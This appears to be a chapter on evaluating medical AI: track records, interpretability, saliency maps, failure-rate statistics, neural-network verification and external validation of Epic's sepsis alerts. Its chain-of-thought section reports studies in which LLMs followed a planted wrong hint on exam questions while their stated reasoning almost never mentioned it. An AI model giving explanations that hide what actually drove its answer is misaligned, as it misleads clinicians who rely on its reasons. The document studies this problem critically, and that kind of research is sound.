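A track record always describes a class of cases, and a patient belongs to many classes at once. This is the *reference-class problem*, and it is the main difficulty for anyone who wants to rely on track records alone. Suppose the invented hospital looks again at its 187 sepsis alerts:

| Alerts for | Number of alerts | Number right | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
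| All patients | 187 | 24 | 13% |
| Patients with recent surgery | 60 | 3 | 5% |
| Patients over 80 | 40 | 10 | 25% |
| Patients over 80 with recent surgery | 4 | 1 | 25% |

The alert now sounds for a woman of 84 who had a hip operation last week. She belongs in every row. The bottom row describes her best, but it has only four alerts, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 5% to 70%. If she also takes steroids, there may be no earlier patient like her. As the classes get narrower, they fit her better but go from having plenty of data to having hardly any.

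Grote raises a version of this objection, that a model's overall performance may not establish its reliability in a single case. Durán's definition partly contains the problem. He borrows the idea that a reliable instrument does well "over an appropriate range of cases", which leaves open what makes a range appropriate. He accepts that some algorithms are only *locally* reliable, and gives the example of Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that recommended cancer treatments. In South Korea and Denmark, only a fraction of its recommendations matched or came close to the local doctors' judgement.

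Defenders of track records can reply that the rest of medicine has the same problem. Grote himself notes the parallel with drug trials, which measure a drug's average effect without showing how it will affect a particular patient. A surgeon's success rate also depends on which of her patients one counts. If the objection were enough to rule out relying on a model, it would rule out most treatments too.

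Sometimes the choice of class doesn't affect the decision. A quick bedside check is probably worthwhile whether this woman's chance of sepsis is 5% or 25%. But a doctor would want evidence about patients more like her before giving her strong antibiotics. Ratti and Zuchowski's learning ensemble would help because it requires results by subgroup and stated limits on use.

These replies don't settle how to tell which differences between patients matter, which testers must know to divide patients into useful classes. With a drug, physiology gives some guidance, so if the kidneys clear the drug from the blood, kidney disease is likely to matter and eye colour is not. An opaque image model might be more sensitive to the make of the scanner than to the patient's age, and testers would have no physiological reason to check for that. They can check the differences they suspect, and an explanation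 of the model might help them find others. It would not solve the problem, though, because the weights in even the simplest risk score come from one group of patients, and the next group may be different.

### Models that people can read

People who ask for an explanation may want either a model simple enough to read or a second program that gives a simplified account of what an opaque model did. Babic and colleagues call the first "interpretable" AI and the second "explainable" AI. Epic's first sepsis alert was interpretable to anyone who had its weights. An interpretable model's explanation is the calculation itself, so it cannot misdescribe the model in the way a second program's account can.

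The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that consequential decisions call for readable models rather than opaque ones with added explanations. In Grote's account of her argument, added explanations often misrepresent the model, and readable models can be just as accurate if developers choose the variables carefully and use better data. Some evidence supports the claim about accuracy for data from ordinary patient records. *Why we do need Explainable AI for Healthcare* (2022) cites a stroke-prediction model that performed as well as the most accurate algorithms and was as readable as the scoring methods doctors already use. Babic and colleagues agree that complex models may offer little advantage when the data consist of a few meaningful facts about each patient.

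Interpretable models are harder to build for images, because a single pixel means almost nothing by itself. As a compromise for mammograms, Rudin and her colleagues, led by Alina Jade Barnett, built a neural network that compares a suspicious area with typical examples of the edges of lumps, which it learned partly from markings by radiologists. It highlights the area and bases its estimate on the resemblance. Its AUROC was about 0.84, against 0.91 for the radiologists. Grote notes that nobody had compared it with an unrestricted network, so it was unclear how much the design reduced accuracy.

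Grote nevertheless prefers this approach to added explanations and reliabilism. He expects models with built-in medical knowledge to perform more consistently across settings, and would give up some peak performance for that, but he admits the evidence is thin. Bektaş and Gönen (2025), in *Machine Learning for Medicine Must Be Interpretable, Shareable, Reproducible and Accountable*, make a similar demand. Besides comparison with typical cases, they recommend models that keep only a handful of variables, and networks in which each variable's separate contribution can be plotted. They concede that very simple scores may be inaccurate on complex data.

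Reading a model can reveal a danger that testing misses. Caruana and colleagues found that a model for predicting deaths from pneumonia ranked patients with asthma as low risk. The pattern was real, because hospitals treated these patients so intensively that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the ranking to decide who could go home would have withheld the treatment that was keeping them alive. A test on held-out records would not have revealed the problem, since the patients in those records had received the same treatment.

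Caruana and colleagues took the case as a reason to prefer readable models. Ratti and Zuchowski, following London, think the mistake concerned the model's purpose. Triage depends on how ill patients would be without the usual care, but the data recorded how they did with it. Proper documentation would have shown this mismatch if someone had thought to ask about treatment. Anyone who reads a model and sees asthma lowering the risk of death will ask about treatment, so here an explanation prompts a necessary question that a performance score would not.

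*The virtues of interpretable Medical AI* argues that a preference for accurate opaque systems may itself be a "lethal prejudice", in reply to the charge that choosing a less accurate but readable model means accepting avoidable deaths. Accuracy benefits patients only through the people who use the system, and in some cases they may do better with a weaker model that they understand. Because this is a claim about results, a track record could settle it, as long as the record covers what happens to patients and not just how often the model is right.

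### Blame, bias and fair shares

*Machine learning in medicine*, an article in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, argues that interpretability should be a top priority alongside empirical testing, partly for legal reasons. In its hypothetical example, a model mistakes COVID-19 for a cold, so a patient who needs a ventilator goes home. The doctor seems more to blame if she understood the model's faulty logic and followed it anyway than if she had no way of understanding it, so interpretability affects who is accountable.

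The article also describes a case from 2018 in which a doctor followed a program's recommendation of two weight-loss drugs that were unsafe for the patient, who died. A court first ruled for the doctor and the software company, after finding that the medical expert knew too little about programming, but an appeal succeeded. The program may not have used AI, and the doctor could have avoided the error without understanding its code if she had known that the drugs were dangerous for this patient.

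Durán and Jongsma respond to the argument from blame by saying that doctors are already responsible for equipment, such as MRI scanners, whose workings they cannot fully explain. The thought experiment shows that readability can move blame from one person to another, but not that it reduces harm to patients.

The article's argument about bias has a similar weakness. The article says that prejudices in the data are easier to find in a readable model, and its main example is an American healthcare algorithm, applied to millions of people a year, that was biased against Black patients. But researchers discovered that bias by using a large, detailed dataset, without seeing inside the algorithm. Reading the model might have saved them time, as the article says, but their discovery is evidence for testing models on different groups.

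Fairness gives a better reason to insist on readable models. Babic and colleagues, who are sceptical of most demands for explanation, make an exception for a system that allocates scarce dialysis machines. They would accept a less accurate model so that everyone can know the rules in advance. A patient who is denied a machine has a claim to an explanation, and a good success rate with other patients does not provide one.

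### Explanations added afterwards

Most of the opaque models in use were not designed to be understood by people, so a second program has to explain them. For images, the usual explanation is a heat map, or saliency map, which colours the parts of a picture that most affected the output. In a simple version, the program takes one mammogram and calculates, for every pixel, how much the model's score would change if that pixel became slightly brighter. If *f* is the score and *xᵢ* the brightness of pixel *i*, this is the size of the derivative ∂*f*/∂*xᵢ*. The program then colours the pixels with the largest values. A radiologist may feel reassured if the colour falls on a lump, but if it falls on a label in the corner, the model is probably using a shortcut, a cue with no medical relevance.

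LIME is a common tool for explaining predictions based on patient records. It makes many slightly altered copies of one patient's data, runs them through the opaque model, and fits a simple formula to the results. Grote gives an invented example of a patient at high risk of kidney failure, in which the explanation attributes 25% to age, 20% to high blood pressure and 15% to a blood test. Babic and colleagues stress that such a formula only approximates the model.

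An explanation is *faithful* if it reflects what produced the output. A heat map that highlights a lump can look sensible without being faithful, since it could highlight the lump just because lumps have sharp edges, whatever the model was using. In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues devised two tests of faithfulness, which Grote describes. The first compared heat maps for a trained network with those for an untrained network with random weights. The second compared maps for a normally trained network with those for one trained on shuffled labels, which could learn no real connection between pictures and answers. Faithful maps should change a great deal in both tests, but often the maps hardly changed. A 2021 study by Nishanth Arun and colleagues repeated the finding with models for medical diagnosis.

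A method that fails these tests cannot show what a model has learned. Passing them is not enough to show that the method works, because a map may respond to changes in the weights and still highlight the wrong things. A more direct approach is to change the inputs or the model and see how the predictions change. For a model that predicts kidney injury within 48 hours, for example, developers set the weights of individual variables to zero and checked the effect on its predictions. Grote considers this check useful, though with so many variables it cannot guarantee that the model will perform steadily.

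Even a faithful heat map shows clinicians only where to look, not what to see, as Grote puts it. If the colour covers a shadow in the lung, the doctor still does not know whether its shape, density or texture affected the model's output. Babic and colleagues call the likely result "ersatz understanding", meaning that users believe they understand the model better than they do. They add that changing a few pixels can produce a quite different explanation, and that an inaccurate explanation may mislead investigators after an accident.

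Durán and Jongsma object more broadly that if a second program explains the first, something must justify belief in the second. Its workings may be just as opaque, and a third program would raise the same question. This objection doesn't apply to readable models, which need no second program, though Durán and Jongsma worry that such models may defeat the purpose of using AI. The objection also goes too far for added explanations. A formula with five terms is not opaque, and researchers can measure how closely it matches the model. This measurement is necessary, so an added explanation needs its own track record before it can support reliance on the model.

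The sceptics still see some use for these tools. Ratti and Zuchowski think the tools cannot show that a model works but can reveal when it is using irrelevant cues. Babic and colleagues accept them as a source of ideas for researchers to test, and object mainly to regulators requiring them as a condition of sale. Following up a strange heat map with an experiment does little harm if the map was wrong, but a doctor who accepts a diagnosis because the map looked right may have no later chance to discover a mistake.

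### When a chatbot gives its reasons

LLMs can write out reasons for an answer, known as a *chain of thought*. These reasons may not show how the model reached the answer, though they can appear to because they are in plain language and come from the same model. An LLM produces text piece by piece, and each piece can influence the next, so the written steps may help to produce the answer, or they may be a justification for an answer the model would have given anyway.

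*Faithful or Just Plausible?* (Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues, 2026) tested three models, since replaced by newer versions, on 100 multiple-choice questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. In one experiment, each model gave an answer with its reasoning, then answered again each time one element of that reasoning was blanked out. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer. Initially wrong answers became right at a higher rate than initially right answers became wrong, although the difference was clear for only one model.

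The 10% figure is weaker evidence than it seems. A doctor who diagnoses appendicitis from pain, fever and a blood test might have made the same diagnosis without knowing about the fever, but the fever could still have been one of her reasons. When pieces of evidence overlap, as they often do, removing one at a time understates how much each contributes.

Another of their experiments avoids this problem. The researchers added a line to the question stating that a wrong option was correct.

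| Model | Right answers to unaltered questions | Followed the wrong hint | Mentioned the hint in its reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92% | 74% | Almost never |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89% | 85% | Almost never |

Models that answered about nine in ten questions correctly without the hint mostly chose the wrong answer when it was included. The hint must have caused most of those errors, but two of the three models hardly ever mentioned it. The search for mentions used an automatic text filter, which may have missed subtle ones, but spot checks by hand agreed with it. Similarly, if a doctor includes her own suspicion in a question, the reply may agree with her and list medical reasons, with no sign that her suspicion determined the answer. However, the models did not start to favour option B when it was the right answer to every worked example, so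 not every irrelevant cue had this effect.

Other studies have found similar problems. Afolabi and colleagues describe MedOmni-45°, a 2025 benchmark that tested medical LLMs with seven kinds of hint. No model performed well while also resisting misleading hints and disclosing when it had used them. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) reports that models' stated reasons often had less influence on correct answers than on incorrect ones. It compares such a model to a medical student who has memorised that elderly patients with sudden confusion usually have delirium. The student will do well in multiple-choice exams and could justify each answer without having used that justification to reach it. If a model works this way, a high score is no evidence that its stated reasons produced its answers.

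A doctor can still use the reasons an LLM gives if she treats them as claims about medicine. If the model advises stopping one drug because it interacts with another, she can look up the interaction, even if it played no part in how the model reached its answer. But a sound argument about this patient gives her little reason to expect a sound one about the next, or to rule out that her wording influenced the answer. To judge either, she needs to know how the model has done on many other cases.

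## Setting a tolerable failure rate and confirming it

A hospital that relies on a model's track record has to decide how many cases that record must cover. A model that makes a dangerous mistake in 1 patient out of 50 will still get 100 answers in a row right about 13% of the time. The number of cases needed depends on which mistake the hospital is concerned about and how often it could accept that mistake.

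### Naming the failure and choosing a rate

Suppose a hospital takes a chest X-ray of every patient before planned surgery and wants a model to clear the normal ones without a radiologist looking at them. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) calls for explicit claims, and "the model is safe" is too vague to test. The claim could instead set a limit on how often the model clears an X-ray that shows pneumonia. Sending a normal X-ray to a radiologist is also a mistake, but it takes only a few minutes of the radiologist's time, so it needs a separate, much looser limit.

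The rate also needs a unit. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, give engineering examples, such as failures per hour for a system in constant control and failures per demand for an emergency shutdown system. Suppose 1 in 500 of the hospital's X-rays shows pneumonia, and its radiologists miss 1 in 20 of those. We can say that they miss 5% of pneumonias or that they wrongly clear 1 in 10,000 X-rays, which sounds far better but describes the same performance.

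The natural starting point for the limit is the failure rate of current care. Littlewood and Strigini mention robotic surgery, where a moderately dependable robot would often reduce the risk because human surgeons fail fairly often. By the same reasoning, a model that wrongly clears 1 X-ray in 10,000 would miss no more pneumonias than this hospital misses now. One argument for a stricter limit is that a model's blind spot affects patients wherever it runs, while a radiologist's affects only her own patients. In a clinic with no radiologist, a looser limit might be right. Their later article, *“Validation of ultra-high dependability…” – 20 years on* (2011), calls acceptable risk a socio-political matter that nobody should settle by stretching the technical evidence.

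### The rule of three

Say the hospital settles on 1 in 10,000. If the model's true failure rate is *p* and the test cases are independent, the chance of *n* cases without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To rule out a given *p* with 95% confidence, the hospital needs enough cases that a clean run would be only 5% likely at that rate:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so *np* ≈ 3 and *p* ≈ 3/*n*. This is the *rule of three*: after *n* cases without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended it in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995) to surgeons who have not yet had a disaster with an operation. After 100 operations without one, a surgeon can rule out only rates above about 3%.

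Confirming 1 in 10,000 therefore takes about 30,000 clean X-rays. With only 10,000, a model that fails at exactly that rate would get through without a failure 37% of the time. One failure during the test raises the requirement to about 47,000, according to the limits that Hanley tabulates in *The Poisson Distribution* (2003):

| Failures in the test | Cases needed to confirm 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|
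| 0 | 30,000 |
| 1 | 47,400 |
| 2 | 63,000 |
| 3 | 77,500 |

The hospital should choose a row before testing starts. If it plans for 30,000 cases, sees one failure and extends the test to 47,400, a model whose failure rate is exactly at the limit will pass nearly 8% of the time instead of 5%. If the developers retrain the model to remove the failure, the count of cases restarts from zero, because retraining can change every weight and cause new failures.

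Good models can also fail the test. A model that wrongly clears 1 X-ray in 30,000 is three times better than required, but it has a 63% chance of at least one failure in 30,000 cases.

This arithmetic depends on conditions that Ladkin and Littlewood (2015) set out in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*. The cases must be independent, the chance of failure must stay constant, someone must notice every failure, and future inputs must have the same distribution as the tested ones. They stress that "the same" means identical. They describe software with a maintenance mode in which it stops doing its normal job. If the input that switches this mode on never appears in the old records, the program will fail for a customer whose equipment sends that input, however many clean runs the records show. For the X-ray model, three images of one patient are not three independent cases,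 and 30,000 images from one hospital support a claim only about that hospital.

The bound also leaves out everything the hospital knew before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends including that knowledge because "it is better to be candid than conservative". This helps only if the knowledge is strong. Littlewood and Strigini consider a developer whose method has worked every time so far. For someone who knew nothing about the method beforehand, five successes out of five justify a probability of only 6/7 that the next product will succeed. Even that assumes the next product is like the earlier ones, and they point out that nobody has a good measure of similarity between programs.

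### Guarantees for subgroups

The overall failure rate can be low even when the rate in a small group is much higher. If 1 patient in 100 has scarred lungs and the model wrongly clears 1 in 200 of these patients' X-rays, they add only 1 failure in 20,000 to the total. The rule of three applies to each subgroup separately, as *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* notes for drug side effects. Confirming a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000 in each of ten groups that do not overlap therefore takes 30,000 cases without a failure in each group, or 300,000 altogether. If a group makes up 2% of patients, the hospital needs to take about 1.5 million X-rays to get 30,000 from that group.

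Even 300,000 cases are too few if the hospital wants to be 95% confident about all ten groups at once. A model exactly at the limit in every group would have a 40% chance of passing in at least one by luck. Reducing that chance to 5% takes about 53,000 cases per group. But even a model that fails a tenth as often as the limit allows would have only a 5% chance of getting through the original 300,000 cases without a failure. A hospital will probably have to choose a few groups it has reason to worry about and admit that it doesn't have the same confidence about the others.

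### What aircraft engineers worked out

The argument about the limits of testing comes from research on software for aircraft and other machines whose failure can kill. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system allowed to fail with a probability of one in a billion on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before failing. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years to appear. Littlewood and Strigini also concluded that nobody could demonstrate such reliability for complex software.

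The X-ray model's limit is modest by comparison, and the model fits an exception that Butler and Finelli allow for systems that receive inputs slowly in use but can process them quickly in a test. At a tenth of a second per image, it could read 30,000 stored X-rays in 50 minutes. But as they point out, someone must also decide whether each answer is right. If that takes a radiologist two minutes per X-ray, she'll need 1,000 hours.

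Having two models read every X-ray would greatly reduce the testing needed if the models failed independently. Confirming that a model fails at most once in 100 cases takes only 300 cases without a failure, and two such models would then both fail on at most 1 in 10,000 X-rays. But in experiments cited by Littlewood and Strigini, programs written by separate teams were more reliable together than alone, though much less so than independence would imply. One reason is that some inputs are hard for everyone. A faint pneumonia hidden behind the heart may well fool both models and the radiologist.

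### When the reference labels are wrong

A test is reliable only if its labels are accurate. About 60 of the 30,000 X-rays show pneumonia. Suppose 1% of the labels are wrong, at random. Nearly all of these 300 errors will be normal X-rays labeled as pneumonia, because nearly all the X-rays are normal. A perfect model will classify those X-rays as normal, and the test will count each one as a missed pneumonia. The model will therefore appear to fail about 1% of the time, which is 100 times the limit. Testing more X-rays won't help, because the number of wrong labels grows in proportion.

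Real label errors are not random and probably cluster on the images that are hardest to read. Cabitza and colleagues recommend several expert readers per image and, where possible, diagnoses from post-mortems, which makes 30,000 labels even more expensive. A panel could more cheaply re-read only the 300 or so X-rays where the model and the label disagree. This can identify correct outputs that were counted as failures, but it misses cases where the model and the label agree and are both wrong, so the panel should also re-read a random sample of the agreements. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* similarly advises checking how thoroughly investigators looked for harm when a trial of a treatment reports none.

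The hospital could instead test only on X-rays known to show pneumonia. At this hospital, missing fewer than 1 in 20 of them amounts to wrongly clearing fewer than 1 X-ray in 10,000, and the rule of three requires only 60 cases without a miss. A panel could check 60 images carefully. But the images would have to be typical of all the pneumonias patients have, and the hospital's records mostly contain the ones its radiologists noticed. The records would include few of the faint ones the radiologists missed, which are the most important for the model to catch.

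Littlewood and Strigini deny setting a fixed limit on what testing can show, since the limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for. If the hospital can afford reliable labels for only 3,000 randomly chosen X-rays, the lowest failure rate it can confirm is 1 in 1,000. It might then use the model only to set the order in which a radiologist reads all the X-rays.

### Proving something about a network

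Testing covers only the inputs someone has tried. *Formal verification* uses mathematical proof to cover every input in a defined set. For image models, the set usually consists of all the images close to a given one. Take an X-ray *x* and a small distance ε. The property to prove is that every image *x′* whose pixels each differ from those of *x* by at most ε gets the same classification:

if |*x′ᵢ* − *xᵢ*| ≤ ε for every pixel *i*, then class(*x′*) = class(*x*)

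Researchers call this *local robustness*. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes problems where ε is 1/255, a single step on the usual brightness scale. Each image consists of only 3,072 numbers, but if each number can stay the same or move one step up or down, there are 3³⁰⁷² possible images, far too many to test one by one.

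A verifier calculates with ranges instead of trying every image in the set. Suppose a unit in the network computes 2*a* − *b*, where *a* is between 0.4 and 0.6 and *b* is between 0.1 and 0.3. The result must lie between 2 × 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.5 and 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1. The verifier computes such ranges layer by layer until it has one for the final pneumonia score minus the final "normal" score. If that whole range is above zero, the verifier has proved that the network classifies every image in the set as pneumonia.

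The final range is often too wide to show whether the property holds, because simple ranges ignore how values depend on each other. If two units both output *a*, their difference is always 0, but their ranges alone would allow anything from −0.2 to 0.2. α,β-CROWN, the tool that won in 2026, reduces this problem by using linear formulas as bounds. It also splits the verification into cases. Many networks use units that output 0 when their sum is negative and the sum itself otherwise, so the verifier can treat the two cases separately and get tighter bounds in each. This method, called *branch and bound*, can double the work with every split. The verifier may find a proof, find an image that breaks the property, or run out of time.

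The competition gives a rough idea of what is feasible. In 2025, eight teams worked on 25 sets of problems (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). In 2026, the sets that at least half the teams had voted for included networks of 2.5 to 3.8 million weights that classify small photographs, with 100 seconds allowed per problem. Vision transformers, which share their basic design with LLMs, are harder to verify, so the organisers of that set used tiny ones with about 70,000 weights. The largest network had 138 million weights, but some of its problems let only one pixel change. Teams attempted networks of these sizes but did not necessarily solve every problem. By comparison, a full-size chest X-ray has millions of pixels, and large LLMs have billions of weights.

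Medical applications are therefore limited. In *NNV3*, Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026) present a verifier that can handle some networks for three-dimensional medical scans, but they found exact verification infeasible for large networks that outline the lungs on X-rays. For these networks, they run the network on sampled inputs and use conformal inference to obtain a guarantee that holds with a stated probability.

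The 2026 competition also included a filter for medical chatbots with only about 4,000 weights. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers, and the filter uses them to put the sentence in one of two classes. For each sentence in one class, the researchers generated rewordings, treated the 30 numbers for each rewording as a point, and drew the smallest box around those points. The verifier then tries to prove that the filter puts every point in the box in the same class as the original sentence. The proof does not cover the language model that produces the numbers, and a patient's own wording could fall outside the box.

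Verifiers can also contain bugs. Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks*, showed that earlier programs for certifying robustness could be exploited to certify outputs that were not robust. They wrote a certifier and formally verified its code. The competition's organisers deduct 150 points for a wrong result and award 10 for a right one. A certificate also applies only to the trained network it was produced for. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) reports that robustness can differ greatly between models trained from different random starting points, so a hospital needs new proofs after every retraining.

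### A stable answer can be wrong

Local robustness means that a model's answer stays the same for all nearby images, whether or not the answer is right. A model that calls every X-ray normal is perfectly robust at any distance, but it misses every case of pneumonia. If a model misreads an X-ray, a proof of robustness around that X-ray shows that it misreads all the nearby images too.

A larger distance does not solve this. Some X-rays are borderline, and a slightly denser shadow should change the answer, so requiring the same answer over a wide range would make the model wrong on some of them. Pixel distance is also a poor measure of the differences that matter in a hospital. If the patient turns slightly, many pixels change a lot while the diagnosis stays the same. One set of competition problems does cover the movement of a camera in a room, but only over distances such as a hundredth of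 a millimetre.

To prove that the model is correct, someone would need a formal definition of "this scan shows pneumonia" that sorts every possible grid of pixels into those that show it and those that do not. Nobody has such a definition, and anyone who did could program it directly instead of using a learned model. The hospital can test the model against X-rays that radiologists have labelled, but testing has the problems of sample size and wrong labels.

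Verification can establish more when the inputs have a medical meaning. For a small sepsis model that uses laboratory results, a verifier might prove that a rise in lactate, a blood marker of severe illness, never lowers the score. If doctors had required that asthma never lower the predicted risk of death from pneumonia, a verifier could have exposed the problem Caruana and colleagues found. But someone has to think of the property first, and doctors have to judge whether it is medically right.

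### The ordinary code around the model

Much of a medical AI product is ordinary code, for which people can write exact requirements. For example, the hospital's pharmacists can set a maximum dose *L* for a patient's weight to limit dose-AI, the imagined program that calculates chemotherapy doses. A few lines of code can pass on the program's output if it is a number from 0 to *L*, and otherwise block it and call a pharmacist, so no dose above *L* gets through. This proof covers every possible output, so it holds however large or opaque the model is.

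Programmers can prove other useful properties in the same way, such as that the code converts units correctly, or that every case the model declines to answer goes onto a doctor's worklist. *From Black-Box Confidence to Measurable Trust in Clinical AI* (Zabolotnii, Holinko and Antonenko, 2026) proposes building clinical AI around a core of fixed rules, with an LLM that checks the results against the patient's circumstances and flags discrepancies. The paper does not prove anything about the design's code, but fixed rules are much easier to verify than an LLM.

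Littlewood and Strigini warn that such a proof applies to a formal description of a product and its surroundings, which may not match the real world. If a nurse enters a weight in pounds where the program expects kilograms, *L* could be more than twice what it should be, and code that has been proved correct will still enforce that limit. A dose below *L* can also be too high for someone with failing kidneys, or too low to treat the cancer. The proof does not cover these errors, so the hospital should concentrate its test cases on them.

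## Testing the model in the hospital that will use it

A hospital that buys a model needs to know how well it works on the hospital's own patients, and results from other patients may not show that. *External validation* means testing a finished model on patients from places or times that its developers did not use. Outside teams have tested the two versions of Epic's sepsis alert at about 30 American hospitals, with overall AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.94. Differences between patients explain some of that range, but a surprising amount comes from how each team decided what to count.

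### The first version

Epic released the first version of its sepsis model in 2018. According to Healthcare Innovation, the company built it on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83. In 2021 Karandeep Singh, Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at their own hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. At the threshold the hospital used, the alert flagged 18% of patients and missed 67% of those with sepsis. Of the patients it flagged, 12% had sepsis.

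Epic objected. Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes the company's argument that a higher threshold would have suited doctors and nurses because it reduces false positives. A higher threshold would also have made the alert miss more septic patients, when it was already missing two-thirds of them. Changing the threshold would also not change the AUROC.

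In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Singh attributes the difference between the two AUROCs to how sepsis was labelled. Epic counted patients as septic if the hospital billed for sepsis, and billing practices vary between hospitals. It also dated the onset of sepsis from the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. The model therefore learned to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Singh's team used criteria closer to those of US health authorities and left out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. Singh did not think Epic had miscalculated. The two AUROCs measure different things, and his team's is the relevant one for a nurse who wants early warning.

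The first version also took antibiotic orders as an input. Once a doctor suspects an infection and orders antibiotics, the score can rise, and a test that counts the higher score as a successful prediction gives the program credit for the doctor's suspicion. This is a case of *label leakage*, in which information about the answer gets into the inputs. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much it could matter. They took 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan and scored the same model three times, each time discarding more of the late predictions:

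| Predictions counted | AUROC | PPV | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Only those before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

A sign of treatment meant an order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test. In 85% of the septic hospitalisations, staff placed such an order before the patient met the formal criteria. The bottom row is therefore the one that shows whether the alert gave staff new information, and it shows that the alert did not.

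Leakage probably explains only part of the Epic model's fall in AUROC from 0.62 to 0.47. A good part of the fall may just reflect how hard it is to predict sepsis early in a stay, when the records contain less information. They held a median of 22 clinical orders at the first sign of treatment, against 79 when patients met the sepsis criteria. Kamran and colleagues also built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without any orders, and its AUROC fell too, from 0.60 to 0.51.

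The model did not do much better in tests elsewhere. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) examined 145,885 visits to two emergency departments in Houston. It found that 31% of alerts were for patients who had sepsis at some point in their stay, but only 7.6% were for patients whose sepsis began within six hours after the alert. Half of the septic patients the model flagged already had sepsis at the time of the alert.

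Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, pooled the published tests of several Epic models. For the first sepsis model, they found an average AUROC of 0.65, with single hospitals ranging from 0.54 to 0.72. They estimated that 99.7% of that variation reflected real differences between the results rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to how the model will perform at any one hospital. The average is also less reliable than its 922,754 patients suggest, because two of the three studies covered the same Michigan hospital in overlapping periods and probably counted many patients twice.

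The other study covered nine hospitals. Malcom reports in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the model did worse at hospitals where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. The researchers suggested that sepsis is harder to distinguish from the other illnesses of very sick patients.

Epic responded that the pooled review mostly covered first-generation models, according to TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance*. That is correct for sepsis, since every pooled test evaluated the first version of the sepsis model.

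### The second version at four health systems

Epic trained the second version, released in 2022, on a clinical definition of sepsis instead of billing codes, and hospitals can refit it to their own past patients. Wong and colleagues tested both versions on the same 227,091 encounters, including emergency visits as well as admissions, at four health systems that had refitted the second version. The AUROC per encounter was between 0.65 and 0.84 for the first version and between 0.82 and 0.92 for the second, which did better at every site. Both were tested against the same definition of sepsis, so the improvement isn't due to a difference in patients or definitions.

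The sites still differed a great deal:

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC per encounter | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUROC per prediction, for sepsis in the next four hours | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| Score that catches 60% of septic patients | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV per encounter at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis that began in the emergency department | 39% | 44% | 72% | 60% |
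| Septic encounters left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The AUROCs may be higher at Emory and MetroHealth because the patients without sepsis were less ill, not because the model is better there. Someone with a sprained wrist is easy to tell from a septic patient, and half the patients without sepsis at those two systems left within about five hours. At Michigan and Oregon, both large referral centres, the patients without sepsis stayed longer and many were probably seriously ill. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, found a similar spread within one health system, Mass General Brigham. For sepsis in the next eight hours, the AUROC was 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

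The alert threshold needed to catch 60% of septic patients ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a score of 30 means something different in each one. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60% of its septic patients, perhaps far fewer. Using Michigan's threshold of 14 would have given Emory more alerts, most of them false.

A higher AUROC does not guarantee a higher PPV. The model ranked patients best at MetroHealth, but its PPV there was only the third highest. Its false-alarm rate was a third of Oregon's, 4% against 12%, but sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth as at Oregon.

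The last row of the table affects how the model's sensitivity should be read. Epic advises against using scores from the first hour unless a blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. Wong and colleagues therefore excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria in that hour without a blood count. At Michigan this removed 30% of the septic encounters, and the model caught 60% of the rest. Counting the excluded patients as missed, which they were from the ward's point of view, lowers the sensitivity to about 42% at Michigan but only to 54% at Emory. A hospital with a slow laboratory could miss more septic patients this way than it would catch by switching to a better model.

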